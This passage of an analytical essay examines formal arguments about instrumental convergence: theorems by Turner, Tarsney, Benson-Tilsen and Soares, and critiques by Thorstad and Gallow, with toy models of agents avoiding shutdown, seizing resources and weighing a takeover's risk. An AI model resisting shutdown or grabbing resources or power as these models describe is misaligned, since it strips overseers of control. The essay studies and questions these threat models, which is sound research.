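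A forecaster therefore has to check whether the agent would lose an option by not acting now. It usually would if it failed to avoid shutdown, but often wouldn't if it failed to collect money or fuel, because an agent that knows its goal might get everything it needs without them.

### Permuted goals and actual agents

We learn little about an agent by counting rearrangements of its goals, because it has only one set of goals. Thorstad describes an agent in the two-room environment that values being shut down at 3, each spot in the left room at 2 and each spot in the right room at 1, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a spot in one of the rooms, the agent enters that room instead. But the agent acts only on the values it has, so Thorstad concludes that facts about rearranged values are "motivationally inert". They are relevant to what will happen only if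 the agent could easily have had those values instead.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote, where they say that their use of "most" weights every rearrangement equally, though some may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which a purely symmetric prior doesn't take into account. But they add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour harmful ways of gaining power.

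The weights can easily reverse the forecast. In the Pac-Man example, being eaten is best under two of the six arrangements, and escaping is best under the other four. If the observer thinks each of those two is ten times as likely as each of the other four, the probability that the agent goes to the ghost is 20/24, or about 83%.

Thorstad's objection shows that nobody can infer a claim about most agents from one about most reward functions without saying how likely the reward functions are. The theorems still hold, and the objection doesn't affect an observer who has good reason to hold a symmetric prior. Krakovna and Kramar tried to restrict the swaps to training-compatible goals, meaning goals that training could have produced, but they then gave all of those goals equal probability.

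### Turner's later reservations

Turner initially drew strong conclusions from these results, predicting in his 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world.

A year later, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the theorems. Turner still thought the post was beautiful, but called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the aims we intend. Turner thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also criticised prominent counting arguments that AI systems should be expected to deceive their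 developers.

The objection about rewards concerns how training works. The reward function in a Markov decision process represents what the agent wants, but in reinforcement learning it is a signal programmers use to adjust a neural network. Turner and Tadepalli explain that this signal affects how the network generalises, but doesn't ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations. The agent in CoinRun, for example, didn't pursue it.

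The mathematics still applies to an agent that plans well and has a stable goal, if we read *R* as that goal. But an observer can't forecast what trained agents will do just by listing the reward functions a programmer might write and working out what would be optimal for each. The observer would also need to know how likely training with each reward is to produce each goal.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

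Turner and Tadepalli wrote their paper partly to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any process that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a utility function. The process is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the setting can redirect it from A to B.

More exactly, suppose *n* rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of the resulting settings are ever the same. Then among the rearranged versions of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. The proof is the same matching argument as before, except that each setting that favours A now has *n* partners instead of one. Turner and colleagues had left open whether having more such rearrangements guarantees a larger majority, and this result shows that it does.

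Many processes meet this condition in the Pac-Man example. An agent that maximises utility meets it with *n* = 2. So does an agent that picks randomly among the three outcomes, since it survives with probability 2/3 whatever its utilities. A third agent that meets it has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only when the dial is at 1, so it survives at five of the six settings. An agent that always goes to the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

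This is a weak sense of "seeking power", as the random agent shows. That agent has no use for survival. It usually survives, but only because two of the three outcomes on the list involve survival. If it instead chose randomly between going left and going right, it would survive half the time. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

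They develop this point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose an agent has a separate reward for each first action and takes the action with the highest reward. At least four times as many rearrangements of those rewards lead it to choose one of the other actions as lead it to go down. The same is true of an agent that doesn't know the rewards at first, tries various actions to learn them, and then settles on the action that looks best.

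Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. An agent whose setting assigns rewards to first actions will still usually do something else and die. An agent whose setting assigns rewards to later outcomes will usually go down, because so many of those outcomes require it to be alive. Both agents are retargetable, but an observer who didn't know what their settings assigned rewards to couldn't tell which forecast to make.

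Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether an agent will leave the first room. They first let it have a separate reward for every screen it could see after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so the overwhelming majority of rearrangements of those rewards favour leaving. But some of those screens differ only in the number of points displayed. Counting them separately is like counting a switched-off machine twice because its lamp could be red or green.

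They also consider a more realistic reward that depends only on which items the player is carrying. There is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. On their account, an agent that has learned to reach both will stay in the first room only if it values a key more than a sword, and swapping those two values makes it leave to get the sword. This single swap guarantees only that the agent leaves under at least half of the rearrangements. The earlier, huge majority came from assuming that the agent might care about every detail of the screen.

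An agent also has to be able to leave the first room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out under any reward of this kind, so rearranging the reward can't redirect it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected to many outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many different tasks. They think this explains why an AI system that can't yet resist shutdown might start to do so as it becomes more capable.

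Greater ability plausibly makes more behaviour possible. But retargetability describes how a training method responds when somebody changes its setting, and people who can aim a method at any outcome won't choose the outcome at random, so Thorstad's objection applies here too. Turner and Tadepalli recognise that their results needn't be worrying if the AI system shares our interests, or if we can redirect it between actions but not between final outcomes.

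### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

These models account for resources such as energy and money only through the states they help an agent reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, represent resources directly. Their model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of all the regions, and it always finds the best strategy.

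A resource in this model can be anything that makes further actions possible, including a technology. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns any resources it uses and produces new ones along the way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind plans like building solar panels, which takes energy at first but eventually repays it. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

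The first case is an agent that is indifferent to some region, meaning its utility is the same whatever happens there. If there is a cheap lunch in that region, and it doesn't use resources that an optimal strategy needs elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes it. This result is weak because another optimal strategy might leave the region alone. But if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy produces resources in that region.

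An agent that does care about the region may still take resources from it. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's utilities for the best and worst states of the region. If the resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy takes some of them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of bits that start as 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit.

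Suppose a home region has four bits, all set to 1, and a second region has six bits, all set to 0. The agent values each 1 in the second region at 1 and each 1 in the home region at *w*. If it leaves the home region alone, it can burn three of the 0s in the second region to change the other three to 1s. If it burns the whole home region, it can change four of the 0s to 1s, then burn one of the remaining two to change the other, which gives it five 1s. Burning the home region therefore gains the agent 2 in the second region and loses it 4*w* at home, so it burns the home region if *w* is less than 0.5 and leaves it alone if *w* is more than 0.5.

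An observer can use this threshold to turn a prior over ends into a forecast. If the observer thinks *w* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the agent burns the home region with probability 1/2. If the observer is 90% sure that the agent doesn't care about the home region at all, and spreads the remaining 10% uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

What happens to a region can also depend on what is available elsewhere. In another example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent can burn a 1 in one region to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region it values more. If a third region contains a 0, the agent burns that instead and leaves the 1 intact. It does this even if it cares more about the third region than the first, because a 0 has no value to the agent unless it spends resources to change it.

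They use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI system would leave Earth alone because space has far more energy. An indifferent agent that can collect energy in both places has no reason to choose between them. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one would have to argue that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

The theorems don show how common such agents are. They apply to each utility function separately, so the observer has to supply the probability that an agent cares little about a given region. If the prior draws a separate utility for each state of the region, as Gallow's does for each world, the probability that the agent is completely indifferent to the region is zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get their strong results by considering agents whose goals concern only some parts of the world. That is a reasonable picture of many goals,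 such as wanting to win at chess, but it is an assumption about what agents want and doesn't follow from not knowing their goals.

The assumptions about the agent's means are equally strong. The agent can act in every region at once, and its actions in one region affect another only through the resources it gains or spends. Having more resources never hurts it. It also knows the result of every strategy, so we can't use the theorems to predict when an agent with limited knowledge would start to behave this way.

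Finally, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so the model is awkward for predicting whether the agent will protect itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death only by adding a rule that, when certain regions enter certain states, the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect.

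## Finding predictions that hold under every ignorance prior

In the two-room environment, a patient agent avoided shutdown 76% of the time, but that figure depends on a prior that drew each reward independently and uniformly. An observer with no reason to choose that prior might settle for a weaker prediction that also holds under others. Tarsney looks for such predictions by asking what an agent is likely to do under every ignorance prior, meaning any prior that is symmetric, rules out no region of utility functions and gives probability zero to complete indifference.

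### Decision trees and lotteries

Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that collects a reward at every step forever. Tarsney uses a finite *decision tree*, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. The agent cares only about the final outcome. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each final outcome.

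Suppose an agent rolls a twelve-sided die to win a boat, a car or a piano. A die with the boat on six faces, the car on four and the piano on two is a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent can choose between two dice, it can also toss a coin of any bias to decide which one to roll, so it can get any mixture of the two lotteries.

An agent that maximises expected utility values a position by the best lottery available there. When it chooses a first step, it cares only about which lotteries it could still get afterwards. Tarsney therefore says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

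He then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose we rank positions in some way, and an agent must choose between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one, tossing a coin if it likes them equally. The ranking is *weakly convergent* if, under every ignorance prior, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position under every such prior, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1 under every such prior. A probability of 50.1% is enough for strict convergence.

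### Four meanings of a wider range

Tarsney examines four ways one position could offer a wider range of lotteries than another. To compare them, suppose the agent already holds the die with six boats, four cars and two pianos, and someone offers to exchange it.

| How the offer compares with the agent's die | What the agent would get | Chance that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A choice between the same die and one with 8 boats, 2 cars and 2 pianos | 2/3 to 3/4 |
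| Interiority | The same die, with the right to repaint any one face | 1 |
| Relabelled inclusion | A choice between a die with 4 boats, 6 cars and 2 pianos and one with 2 boats, 8 cars and 2 pianos | 1/2 |
| Relabelled interiority | A die with 4 boats, 6 cars and 2 pianos, with the right to repaint any one face | 2/3 |

The probabilities in the last column hold under every ignorance prior.

*Inclusion* means that one position offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent can't do worse with the extra lotteries, and some agents will do better. Because agents can mix their strategies, the smaller set of lotteries has no dents or holes. By a standard theorem of geometry, for any lottery outside that set, some utility function rates it above everything inside. Small changes to that utility function don't reverse the preference, so a region of utility functions shares it,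 and an ignorance prior gives every such region some probability. Inclusion is therefore strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent that prefers the car to the boat gains nothing from the die with eight boats and only tosses a coin.

*Interiority* means that the smaller set of lotteries lies inside the larger one without touching its edges. For any lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set, the larger set contains one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Anyone who prefers some of the three prizes to others can improve the die by repainting a face, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

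The other two relations allow the observer to swap the names of the outcomes first. Swapping boats and cars on the agent's die gives the die with four boats and six cars. Under a symmetric prior, the agent is equally likely to prefer its own die or this relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy's side can't make that side less attractive. *Relabelled inclusion* is therefore weakly convergent.

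Tarsney uses an example with the same probabilities as these dice to show that it isn't strictly convergent. An agent that prefers the boat to the car keeps its own die, which has the most boats. An agent that prefers the car accepts the offer and rolls the die with eight cars. The eight-car die is better for agents that would have accepted anyway, but it doesn't lead any others to accept.

*Relabelled interiority* is strictly convergent because, with the extra lotteries, some agents who slightly preferred their own die to the copy now accept instead of refusing. For example, an agent that values the boat at 1, the car at 0.9 and the piano at 0 expects 0.8 from its own die and about 0.78 from the copy, but it can expect about 0.87 if it repaints one of the copy's pianos as a boat. Without repainting, acceptance and refusal were equally likely, so even a few agents switching to acceptance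 makes it more likely.

The dice in this case give exactly 2/3. Call the agent's favourite prize 1, its least favourite 0 and the other *t*. The six ways of assigning these values to the prizes are equally likely, and four of them favour the offer whatever *t* is. (If *t* is 1/2, three favour it and two are ties.)

Some agents still refuse the copy. An agent that wants only the boat has a 1/2 chance of getting it with its own die and at most a 5/12 chance with the copy. Tarsney also argues that some agents refuse, using a position from which the agent can choose only between two certain outcomes. His example doesn't fit his definition, because the available lotteries form a line, which has no interior, but the boat example shows that his conclusion is right.

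Thorstad objected that swapped values needn't be as probable as the originals. His objection applies only to the two relations that use relabelling. For example, an observer who knows that the agent wants only a boat should expect it to refuse both relabelled offers, but should still be certain that it will accept the right to repaint a face of its own die.

### Survival, information and resources

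Tarsney argues that several of the means on Bostrom's list are forms of power in the sense of inclusion or interiority. Survival is one example. A dead agent can't act, so only one lottery is open to it. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, then its options include everything open to a dead agent.

A living agent can't always do that. Someone who wants her life insurance to pay for her daughter's education can't get the money by staying alive and sitting still. Tarsney's further claim that survival will typically satisfy interiority is harder to accept. To have an interior among ten outcomes, an agent needs at least ten different strategies and must be able to shift probability between any two of the outcomes. If the list of outcomes distinguishes futures in which a distant star explodes from futures in which it doesn't, nobody on Earth has an interior. An agent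 that cares only about the star has no reason to survive.

The machine that could do one of three jobs or switch itself off permanently is a simpler case. If it can also switch itself off later, staying on includes switching off now. If it can't, the relation is only relabelled inclusion, and there is no interior because a machine that stays on gives no probability to being off. It is still more likely than not to stay on, with probability 3/4 if no two outcomes tie. The lowest probability under any ignorance prior is 5/8, which occurs when the machine ranks one outcome below the other three and values those three equally. With probability 1/4, the lowest-ranked outcome is being off, so the machine stays on. Otherwise it is indifferent between staying on and switching off and chooses either with equal probability, which gives a total of 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. Tarsney mentions that relations somewhat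 weaker than relabelled interiority can be strictly convergent, and this is an example.

Information is the case that has been studied longest. If an agent can learn something before it chooses, without giving anything up, it can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. So it keeps every lottery it had, and it may gain new ones by letting its choice depend on what it learns.

The statistician I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1967. *Good's theorem* holds that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before it acts. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that a "free" observation must take no time and forfeit no opportunities, as well as cost no money. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

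In their example, you can bet $1 at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, after a tipster gives you a free forecast of whether it will win. Suppose you think the horse has an even chance, the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and his forecasts are right 80% of the time. Without the tip, your average gain is zero whether or not you bet. If you bet only when he forecasts a win, you gain a dollar with probability 0.4 and lose one with probability 0.1, for an average gain of 30 cents. The tip would be just as useful to someone who wanted to lose money, because he could bet only when the tipster forecast a loss.

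The proof compares choosing one act for all possible results of the observation with choosing the best act for each result. Ahmed and Salow liken this to taxes. If the government picks the tax regime that raises the most revenue in each state, the national total can't be lower than under any single regime. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected gain is positive whenever there is some chance that the result would change what the agent does.

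Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Observing something must not change it, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to check that it is dry. The agent must also expect to learn properly from the result and then choose well, unlike a compulsive loser. The theorem fails for agents that follow evidential decision theory, such as the one in Gallow's example that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction.

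Ahmed and Salow add a stranger exception. In their example, a clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, buy the even ticket and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, that you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open. If you could, you would know the hand was at the middle one.

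You avoid the glance because you foresee that you will choose badly afterwards. It doesn't take any lotteries away, since you could still look and then buy nothing. Tarsney rules out such cases by assuming that agents are certain they will keep maximising expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* raises another exception, which is that Good's theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

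For a forecaster, the most important exception is probably the presence of other agents. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) discusses two firms that make the same product. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm makes 6 units, knowing that the second firm's best reply is to make only 3. The price falls to 3 and the second firm earns 9. Seeing the first firm's output leaves the second firm worse off because the first firm knows it will be seen and makes more units as a result.

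General resources such as money and energy satisfy interiority if they would let the agent do a little better at anything it might want. Tarsney grants that this is quite idealised. For example, if money could turn boats into cars and cars into boats but could not add or remove pianos, an agent that liked boats and cars equally would have no use for it.

All of these arguments also assume that agents care only about final outcomes. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, agents can also care about their acts, so two different first steps never lead to the same outcome. Every lottery available after one step gives zero probability to the outcomes of the other, so neither step's set of lotteries can include the other's, and neither set has an interior. Only relabelled inclusion can still apply, and it guarantees no more than even odds.

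Tarsney considers a version of this problem in which the agent dislikes seeking power. He accepts that we could then never be certain what it would do. But he suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think it no more likely to dislike power than to like it, in which case the agent might still choose power more often than not. That is reasonable for such an observer, but it again relies on the symmetry of the prior.

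### Choices that no ranking can predict

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so none of the four relations will rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents choose.

An official is about to be posted at random to one of four towns, and she can use a favour to change the odds in one of two ways. Option A removes one town and raises the probability of each of the other three to 1/3. Option B raises one town's probability to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/6 each.

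Tarsney calls an agent *easy to please* if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and *hard to please* if it finds most of them nearly as bad as possible. An official who dreads one town and is content with the rest prefers option A, which gives her an expected utility of 1, to option B, which gives her 5/6. An official who wants only one town prefers B, which gives her 1/2, to A, which gives her 1/3. As with the dreaders and obsessives discussed earlier, an observer with an ignorance prior can still be almost sure that the official is easy to please, or almost sure that she is hard to please. One such observer would be almost certain that she will choose A, and another would be almost certain that she will choose B.

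A complete ranking must place option A above, below or level with option B, and each placement gives the wrong forecast under some ignorance prior. For example, one natural measure of power is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Both options score 31/48, which suggests that the official is equally likely to choose either.

Under one familiar prior that is correct. If we write her utilities for the towns from worst to best as *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, the difference between the two options is

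$$EU_A-EU_B=\frac{x+y+z}{3}-\left(\frac z2+\frac{w+x+y}{6}\right)=\frac{(x+y)-(w+z)}{6}$$

She strikes out a town when her two middle-ranked towns are worth more in total than her best and worst. If we draw the utilities independently from a uniform distribution, this has a probability of exactly 1/2. Other priors that also treat the towns alike can give a probability close to 0 or close to 1.

When the official's choices lead to outcomes only with some probability, the forecast can depend on which ignorance prior we use. If the official could bring about each outcome for certain and no two outcomes tied, the earlier *k*/*n* rule would give the same forecast under every ignorance prior, and we could rank positions by counting outcomes.

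Economists who study freedom of choice have a similar result. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, consider procedures, such as votes and ways of assigning houses, in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. A person's *menu* is the set of outcomes she could get by changing her own report while everyone else's stays the same. If any outcome could be her favourite, one procedure serves her at least as well as another under all preferences only if its menus include every outcome on the other's menus. If an outcome were missing, she would do worse whenever it was her favourite.

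Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if a person's preferences are a completely random ordering without ties, the size of her menu determines how well she is likely to do. Any two menus can therefore be ranked by size, but the ranking, like the count of the machine's lamp colours, depends on which results are listed separately. They count two results as one if the person would be indifferent between them under all her possible preferences. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals would have to decide which preferences are possible before counting results.

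### When nearly any outcome is within reach

*Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, so none would prefer any other position. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

Suppose the official's favour could raise one town's probability to 0.9 instead of 1/2. With independent uniform utilities, the probability that she uses it to raise a town's chances rather than to strike out a town goes up from 50% to 99.4%. If the favour could raise a town's probability to 0.99, that figure would be 99.995%. An official who dreads one town would still strike it out, because that gives her an expected utility of 1 instead of 299/300, though the difference would hardly matter to her. Nearly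 absolute power therefore makes the forecast much firmer, but the forecast still doesn't hold under every ignorance prior. Tarsney allows for this exception, since he expects such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it requires giving up too much.

He concludes that instrumental convergence would be more informative about future AI systems if their abilities gave them a good chance of nearly absolute power. It might not be very informative about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing power closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

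Several agents can have absolute power at once if they defer to one another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend could therefore be certain of getting any pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power to get an outcome depends on the others being unable to prevent it.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, makes this exact for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect by playing as well as possible for each goal it might have, while the other players keep to their actual strategies. Two beginners playing chess can both have the power to win, because perfect play by either one would beat the moves the other will actually make. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds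 up to at least the fixed total, and equals it only when every player is already making the best reply to the rest. When a player improves, its own POWER stays the same, but its opponents can gain less from its mistakes.

So if a hundred equally skilled agents compete for a single prize worth 1, and none makes mistakes the others could exploit, each has POWER of only 1/100. The theorem covers only agents whose interests are completely opposed, and most agents share some interests. But to the extent that capable agents compete, few will face a choice like the official's, where one option nearly guarantees whatever they want.

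## Allowing for costs, risks, limited wants and other agents

A billion dollars would probably help Gallow get many of the things he wants. But he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he cares more about the time it would take, and he might well fail. An observer who knew only that the money would be useful to him would badly overestimate how likely he is to pursue it.

Gallow thinks the phrase "will be incentivised" encourages this mistake. It can mean that an agent would be better off with the money, or that getting the money is worth what the agent would have to do for it. The first is much easier to show, but only the second lets us predict what the agent will do.

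Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources because the costs of doing so would be low. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right, because the hours a task takes and its chance of failure depend on the agent's ability, and an observer can estimate both without knowing what the agent wants. But the observer still doesn't know how much the agent minds losing an hour.

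Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as money or power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

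Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs the third. Thorstad points out that most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people would expect to fail at ruling the world, but they also find the prospect unappealing.

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, or proving one claim when their argument depends on another. Their theorem is about avoiding shutdown, but they then conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents. If an AI system were already trying to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown would explain why they couldn't easily stop it, but not why it was trying to disempower them.

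He considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that the agent needs resources to keep its options open and needs to stop people from closing them off, but an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show that agents seek power, but they define power only as a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

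Thorstad is right that the conjecture doesn't follow from the theorem. But the theorem also covers agents without catastrophic aims, so for an observer with a symmetric prior it does support Goal Pursuit for one means, staying on. To infer that the agent will seize resources, the observer must also assume that it has no easier way to stay on. The machine with three jobs might take over the village to prevent anyone from switching it off, or it might pump water so well that nobody wants to switch it off.

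### How much risk an agent will accept

According to Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an attempt at takeover is rational for an AI system only if the system sees a realistic chance of success. Tarsney thinks it would be especially interesting to calculate how often a random agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves such calculations to future research, but a simple version is easy to work out.

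A singer has a part in a touring opera. She can resign and audition for another company, which lets anyone who passes choose from *k* other parts. With probability *p* she fails and has no work, which she values at 0. An observer who doesn't know her tastes models her values for the parts as independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Let *U* be the value of her present part and *M* the value of the best part on offer. Auditioning has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*M*, so she auditions if *U* is less than that. Since *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is less than (1 − *p*)*M* is simply (1 − *p*)*M*. The observer doesn't know *M* either, but the largest of *k* uniform draws averages *k*/(*k* + 1). Therefore

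$$P(\text{she auditions})=(1-p)\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With two parts on offer, the break-even risk of failure, at which she is equally likely to stay or go, is 0.25. With nine parts, it is about 0.44. With *k* parts, it is 1/2 − 1/(2*k*), which stays below one half however many parts the company offers. Letting her return to her old part after passing would change nothing, because she auditions only if she prefers another part.

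A guaranteed cost has a similar effect. If she can't fail but auditioning takes 0.4 worth of time and trouble, the odds with nine parts are again almost exactly even.

The formula assumes that she knows *p* and that, if she passes, she will get whichever part she chooses. It also assumes that failure is the worst thing that could happen to her, which matters a great deal. The company might give unsuccessful candidates some other part, whose value to her the observer also draws at random, or her old company might take her back. With nine parts on offer, the chance that she auditions is then as follows.

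| If she fails, she gets | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work, worth 0 to her | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Another part of unknown value | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Her old part back | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second row, she is more likely than not to audition at any risk short of certain failure. So an observer who expects the danger of failing to deter an agent with unknown goals is assuming something about those goals. If failure means that people shut the agent down, an ignorance prior gives the observer no reason to expect the agent to rank shutdown below everything else, though the observer would have a reason if they thought the agent probably wanted to get something done.

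The uniform draws matter too. Suppose failure is again worth 0. A singer who dreads one of the ten parts and is content with any other auditions only if she now has that part, so the probability that she auditions is 1/10. A singer who cares about only one part auditions unless she already has it, so the probability is 9/10. Both figures hold for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

Under every ignorance prior, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some risk, though perhaps only a tiny one, to reach a position that would let it improve on its present prospects whatever its goals are (Tarsney's interiority). An agent with a good chance of near-absolute power would have a large *k* and a small *p*, so the formula supports a much more confident prediction about it than about most agents.

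### Wants that are soon satisfied

Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to improve its mind or hoard resources, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The example is clear because the agent is in a hurry. An agent that wanted you to have milk eventually would have time to acquire resources first.

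Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it really has 32. Suppose the chance that it has them is 99.9%, and better equipment would raise this to 99.99%. If a failed attempt to get the equipment would leave it with no paperclips, it should try only if the risk of failure is below about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. So the agent has a use for more resources but would take almost no risk to get them.

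A commenter in the discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* argues that even a "lazy" AI system might build another that works tirelessly to raise the probability that 32 paperclips exist. The commenter compares this to a person who wants to get out of debt but can't concentrate well enough to keep a desk job, and so takes Adderall. An agent can have a reason to create something more ambitious than itself, but in the paperclip example it gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would have to be very confident that its creation wouldn't melt down the paperclips it already has.

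Limited wants make an agent cautious, but they don't stop it from taking a lot of resources when it can do so safely and without giving anything up. To predict what it will do, an observer needs to know how easily it could succeed.

### Agents with several goals

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain.

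Caring about other things affects how far an agent will go to get money more than whether it seeks money at all. Suppose a clerk could work overtime, embezzle from his employer or rob a bank. These would gain him 1, 2 and 3 units of what money can buy, and do 0, 5 and 50 units of harm to others. His utility is the gain minus *w* times the harm, where *w* is the weight he puts on other people.

| *w* | Overtime | Embezzlement | Robbery | What he does |
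|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.5 | Robs the bank |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.85 | 1.5 | Embezzles |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −12 | Works overtime |

An observer can be certain that the clerk will seek money without knowing *w*, but can't tell whether to warn the bank.

Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned agent that would accept the disempowerment of humanity. One gives far too little weight to the harm, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. The clerk with *w* = 0.01 is a small example. The other cares about the harm but could gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs the harm, which he calls *rapid swamping*. If robbing the bank gained the clerk 300 units instead of 3, he would do it even with *w* = 0.3. Concern for others that keeps an agent honest when it has little to gain may therefore not be enough when the gain is large.

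Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training will produce goals as bad as this. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it answered no, because its goal would be to save lives efficiently without causing needless harm. This suggests that a system can bring in aims that its instructions leave out. But one answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how much weight those aims would have if the system were acting and had much to gain.

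### Disliking power as such

Having more options can have drawbacks. Gallow mentions the time an agent spends deliberating, and the resentment and competition it may face if it has more options than others do. For such reasons, it can be rational to prefer a curated list of options.

An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its consequences. Tarsney replied that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think it just as likely to be attracted to seeking power, so the agent could still choose power more often than not.

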